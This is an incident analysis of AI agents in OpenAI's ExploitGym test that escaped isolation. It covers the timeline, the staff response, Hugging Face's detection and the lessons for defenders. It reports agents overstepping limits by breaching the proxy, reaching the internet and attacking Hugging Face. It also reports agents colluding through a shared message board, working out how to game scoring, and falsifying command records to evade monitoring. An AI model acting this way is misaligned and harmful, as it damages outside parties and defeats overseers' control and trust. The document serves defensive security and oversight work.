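The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and other tools. OpenAI relied on separate network controls to keep the container off the internet.

Two internal services had outside access. Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog, fetched software packages for the agents, and WebCache retrieved web pages for workloads that needed them. The isolation therefore depended on these services blocking everything else.

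The agents also shared the proxy and a credential that could write to it, so separate containers did not stop them from communicating.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the incident a classic isolation failure because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. OpenAI stresses the unreported flaws in the proxy, which explain how the agents took control of it but not how they exchanged messages.

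### What staff saw and what they did

The following table is based mainly on OpenAI's report. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What was visible | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents left notes in the proxy asking for files | OpenAI names nobody who noticed | No recorded action |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the proxy and WebCache | An internal team saw notes and some forbidden internet access | No recorded action |
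| 27 June | A port sweep in the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and the proxy | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The proxy failed under heavy use; it contained an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands | Incident responders | Took the proxy offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The repaired proxy was in service | OpenAI staff | Resumed cyber evaluations |
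| 8 July | Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt proxy | OpenAI reports no alert | No recorded action |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's monitoring and staff | Cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual identity requests came from accounts linked to the proxy | OpenAI's security monitoring | Investigated and began to stop the runs |
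| 20 July | Files the agents had stored elsewhere contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's responders | Contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

That last exchange revealed that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident the next day.

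The intervals between these events, calculated from OpenAI's timestamps, are:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First request posted in the proxy, 12 May | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, 20 July | 69 days |
| Agents gain administrator rights over the proxy, 26 June | Responders open an incident, 5 July | 9 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 14 days |
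| Rebuilt proxy goes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet through it, 8 July | 47 hours |
| That first internet access, 8 July | Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | 77 hours |
| That first internet access, 8 July | Identity alert, 19 July | 11½ days |
| Identity alert, 19 July at 12:03 | Responders begin to stop the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

During the 14 days after the port sweep, OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but it was spread among different people. One team had seen the agents' notes in May. In June, the on-call staff found that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and move through the network. Yet according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A single case record linking the May observation to the June alert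 might have changed the decision to resume testing.

The rebuild on 6 July closed the routes that responders knew about, but the proxy could still contact outside servers, and agents could still create directories with the access they needed to install packages. Three requests for outside addresses failed at 12:56 that day, and another request succeeded 35 hours later. OpenAI does not say who sent the failed requests. An analyst who saw them could have asked who sent them and checked whether any later request succeeded.

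The delay on 19 July between the alert and the order to stop also gave agents time to read 956 secrets from a cloud service and take control of a machine that hosted the proxy. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had covered this alert, the runs would probably have stopped before the agents read the secrets.

### Which hunts and boundaries would have applied

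The next table, written in hindsight, matches each point with a hunt and a boundary from the earlier sections. Staff at the time saw these events among the normal traffic of a large research network and did not know which ones would matter.

| Point in the incident | Hunt that applied | Boundary that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the proxy, May | Writes to a service where agents should only read | Read-only access and a separate identity for each run |
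| Internet access, 26 May | Proxy connections to anything other than a package registry | A firewall outside the proxy that permits only registries |
| Port sweep, 27 June | Internal scans, followed by a search for new accounts on the proxy | A network segment with no route to other internal systems |
| Administrator-level compromise, 5 July | Other runs that used the same credential or read the same notes | A private proxy for cyber tests, with fixed packages and no outgoing connection |
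| Internet access, 8 July | First-seen destinations, and successful requests after refusals | The same firewall, retested before the restart |
| Intrusion, 11–13 July | At Hugging Face, unusual use of cloud keys and uploads to public datasets | Isolated data-processing workers that cannot reach cloud metadata or powerful credentials |
| Identity alert, 19 July | An identity that gains permissions and then reads many secrets | A separate cloud account, and no route from the proxy's host to the secrets service |

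Limiting the proxy's outgoing traffic would have helped at several points, but it would not have closed every route the agents used in May. On 26 May, they also used WebCache, which had permission to fetch web pages, to set up a relay on a public hosting service. OpenAI would have had to restrict both the proxy and WebCache.

The agents escaped on 8 July through a permitted service, so better separation between the containers and their host would not have prevented the escape. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's firewall blocked the attempt, and the agent then went through the proxy. An alert about the blocked attempt could have reached staff more than a day before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

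### How Hugging Face detected and investigated the intrusion

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Flaws in the software that Hugging Face's servers use to process uploaded datasets let the agents read secrets and later run commands. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator control over several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

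Hugging Face connected the first signals with help from an AI system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. SANS notes that the early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too weak for staff to escalate.

Hugging Face does not give the time of its first alert in its disclosure, so it is unknown how quickly the company detected the agents. They were active on its systems for about 58 hours, from early on Saturday 11 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Afterwards, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

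Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for the investigation, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face says that this reduced days of work to hours and kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. It recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

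*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is Hugging Face's full forensic account of the incident. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. The investigators reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used as a base. They could count only the actions they recovered, so the true number may be higher.

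SC Media's *Dead drops in public* separately gives upload times for the files in the two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The uploads took place over about eight and a half hours, ending at 01:38 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at about 01:30. They do not know why, but think that an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face therefore faced a much smaller group of agents when it cut their access on 13 July, although that group had still copied source code.

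SANS warns that Hugging Face's logs were full of agents' commentary and test code that looked like malware. A language model that summarises such logs may describe attacks that never happened, and Hugging Face has not published an error rate for its analysis. SANS recommends rebuilding machines from known good copies instead of relying on a reconstruction of the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines it knew the agents had compromised.

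Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's forensic account, so the account is not fully independent. Hugging Face found no tampering with its published software, but Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that this does not prove the agents lacked write access. OpenAI's report shows that they had some. They changed a private code repository and opened a draft code change, which started an automated job. Somebody closed the draft before the change reached any released software.

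### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR and Redwood Research study the risks of advanced AI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message store.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

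Hugging Face believes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not submit these answers because they expected a second check to read their transcripts and disqualify them, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. For defenders, this means that agents can target the systems that grade or monitor them, as well as the data they need.

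The agents therefore tried to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible. These false entries are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its monitors' logs were unaffected, unless the monitors used different logs.

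OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The following topics were out of scope:

- the incidents in May;
- the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- the extent of the security compromise;
- OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too favourably, and they could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

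Their findings are good evidence of how the agents behaved in July, but the public still depends on OpenAI's own account of the decisions staff made in May and June.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and denied its research sandboxes all outgoing network access. It later removed the package proxy from that environment. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. A company that may have to withdraw a model therefore needs a list of every place where the model runs.

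The longer-term changes address several of the weaknesses in the July set-up:

- **MicroVMs.** Untrusted or high-risk code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- **Two independent network layers.** One set of controls is at the sandbox and another is in the surrounding cluster.
- **Host sensors.** These look for unusual processes and attempts to gain extra privileges on the machines that run the sandboxes.
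- **Tripwires.** OpenAI is adding canaries, along with automated probes that test whether its controls still work.
- **Rapid shutdown.** Responders will be able to stop all runs of one test, one type of agent or one type of workload.

Some of this was still under development when OpenAI published its report in August. The DNS fault of 20 September showed that OpenAI had not yet closed every route.

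OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes while it works. The company claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is untested, and assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the researchers' remit.

The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and seldom tried to hide their reasoning. However, OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. A page "more than a day" before the breach could have come as late as 10 July, two days after agents got online. The response on 27 June also showed that a page does not stop an agent.

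### What carries over to ordinary companies

An ordinary company is unlikely to see an attack on this scale from its own coding agents. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters and left out the instructions and automatic reviews that its commercial products use. It also launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold with its commercial software and instructions. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so customers cannot use this result to estimate how many incidents to expect.

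Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Tasks unrelated to hacking can create the same pressure. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it could not open, and it tried to reach them through the proxy. A company should tell its agents to report missing files or access, and should treat repeated failures as a reason to pause the run.

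Many companies also have a package proxy that their build machines share. Those that use Artifactory should install JFrog's updates. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that the release notes for version 7.161.15 list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Even with updates installed, the proxy needs separate credentials for its clients and limits on its outgoing traffic.

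Hugging Face's side of the incident is closer to what most companies could face, because an outside attacker can direct agents at any target. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever executes code, giving service accounts few permissions and using short-lived credentials. A company that processes customers' files should apply these measures to the machines that open those files. It should also search public sites for its own leaked credentials. On 10 July, agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, which gave them accounts they could use to upload files.

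SANS also recommends extending canaries to false accounts and package registries, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones.

The decision of 27 June is the easiest mistake for another company to repeat. Responders often close an alert once they have traced it to an approved test or a known tool, but they should first check whether the test's written scope permits the activity. It would not normally permit a port sweep of the company's own network.
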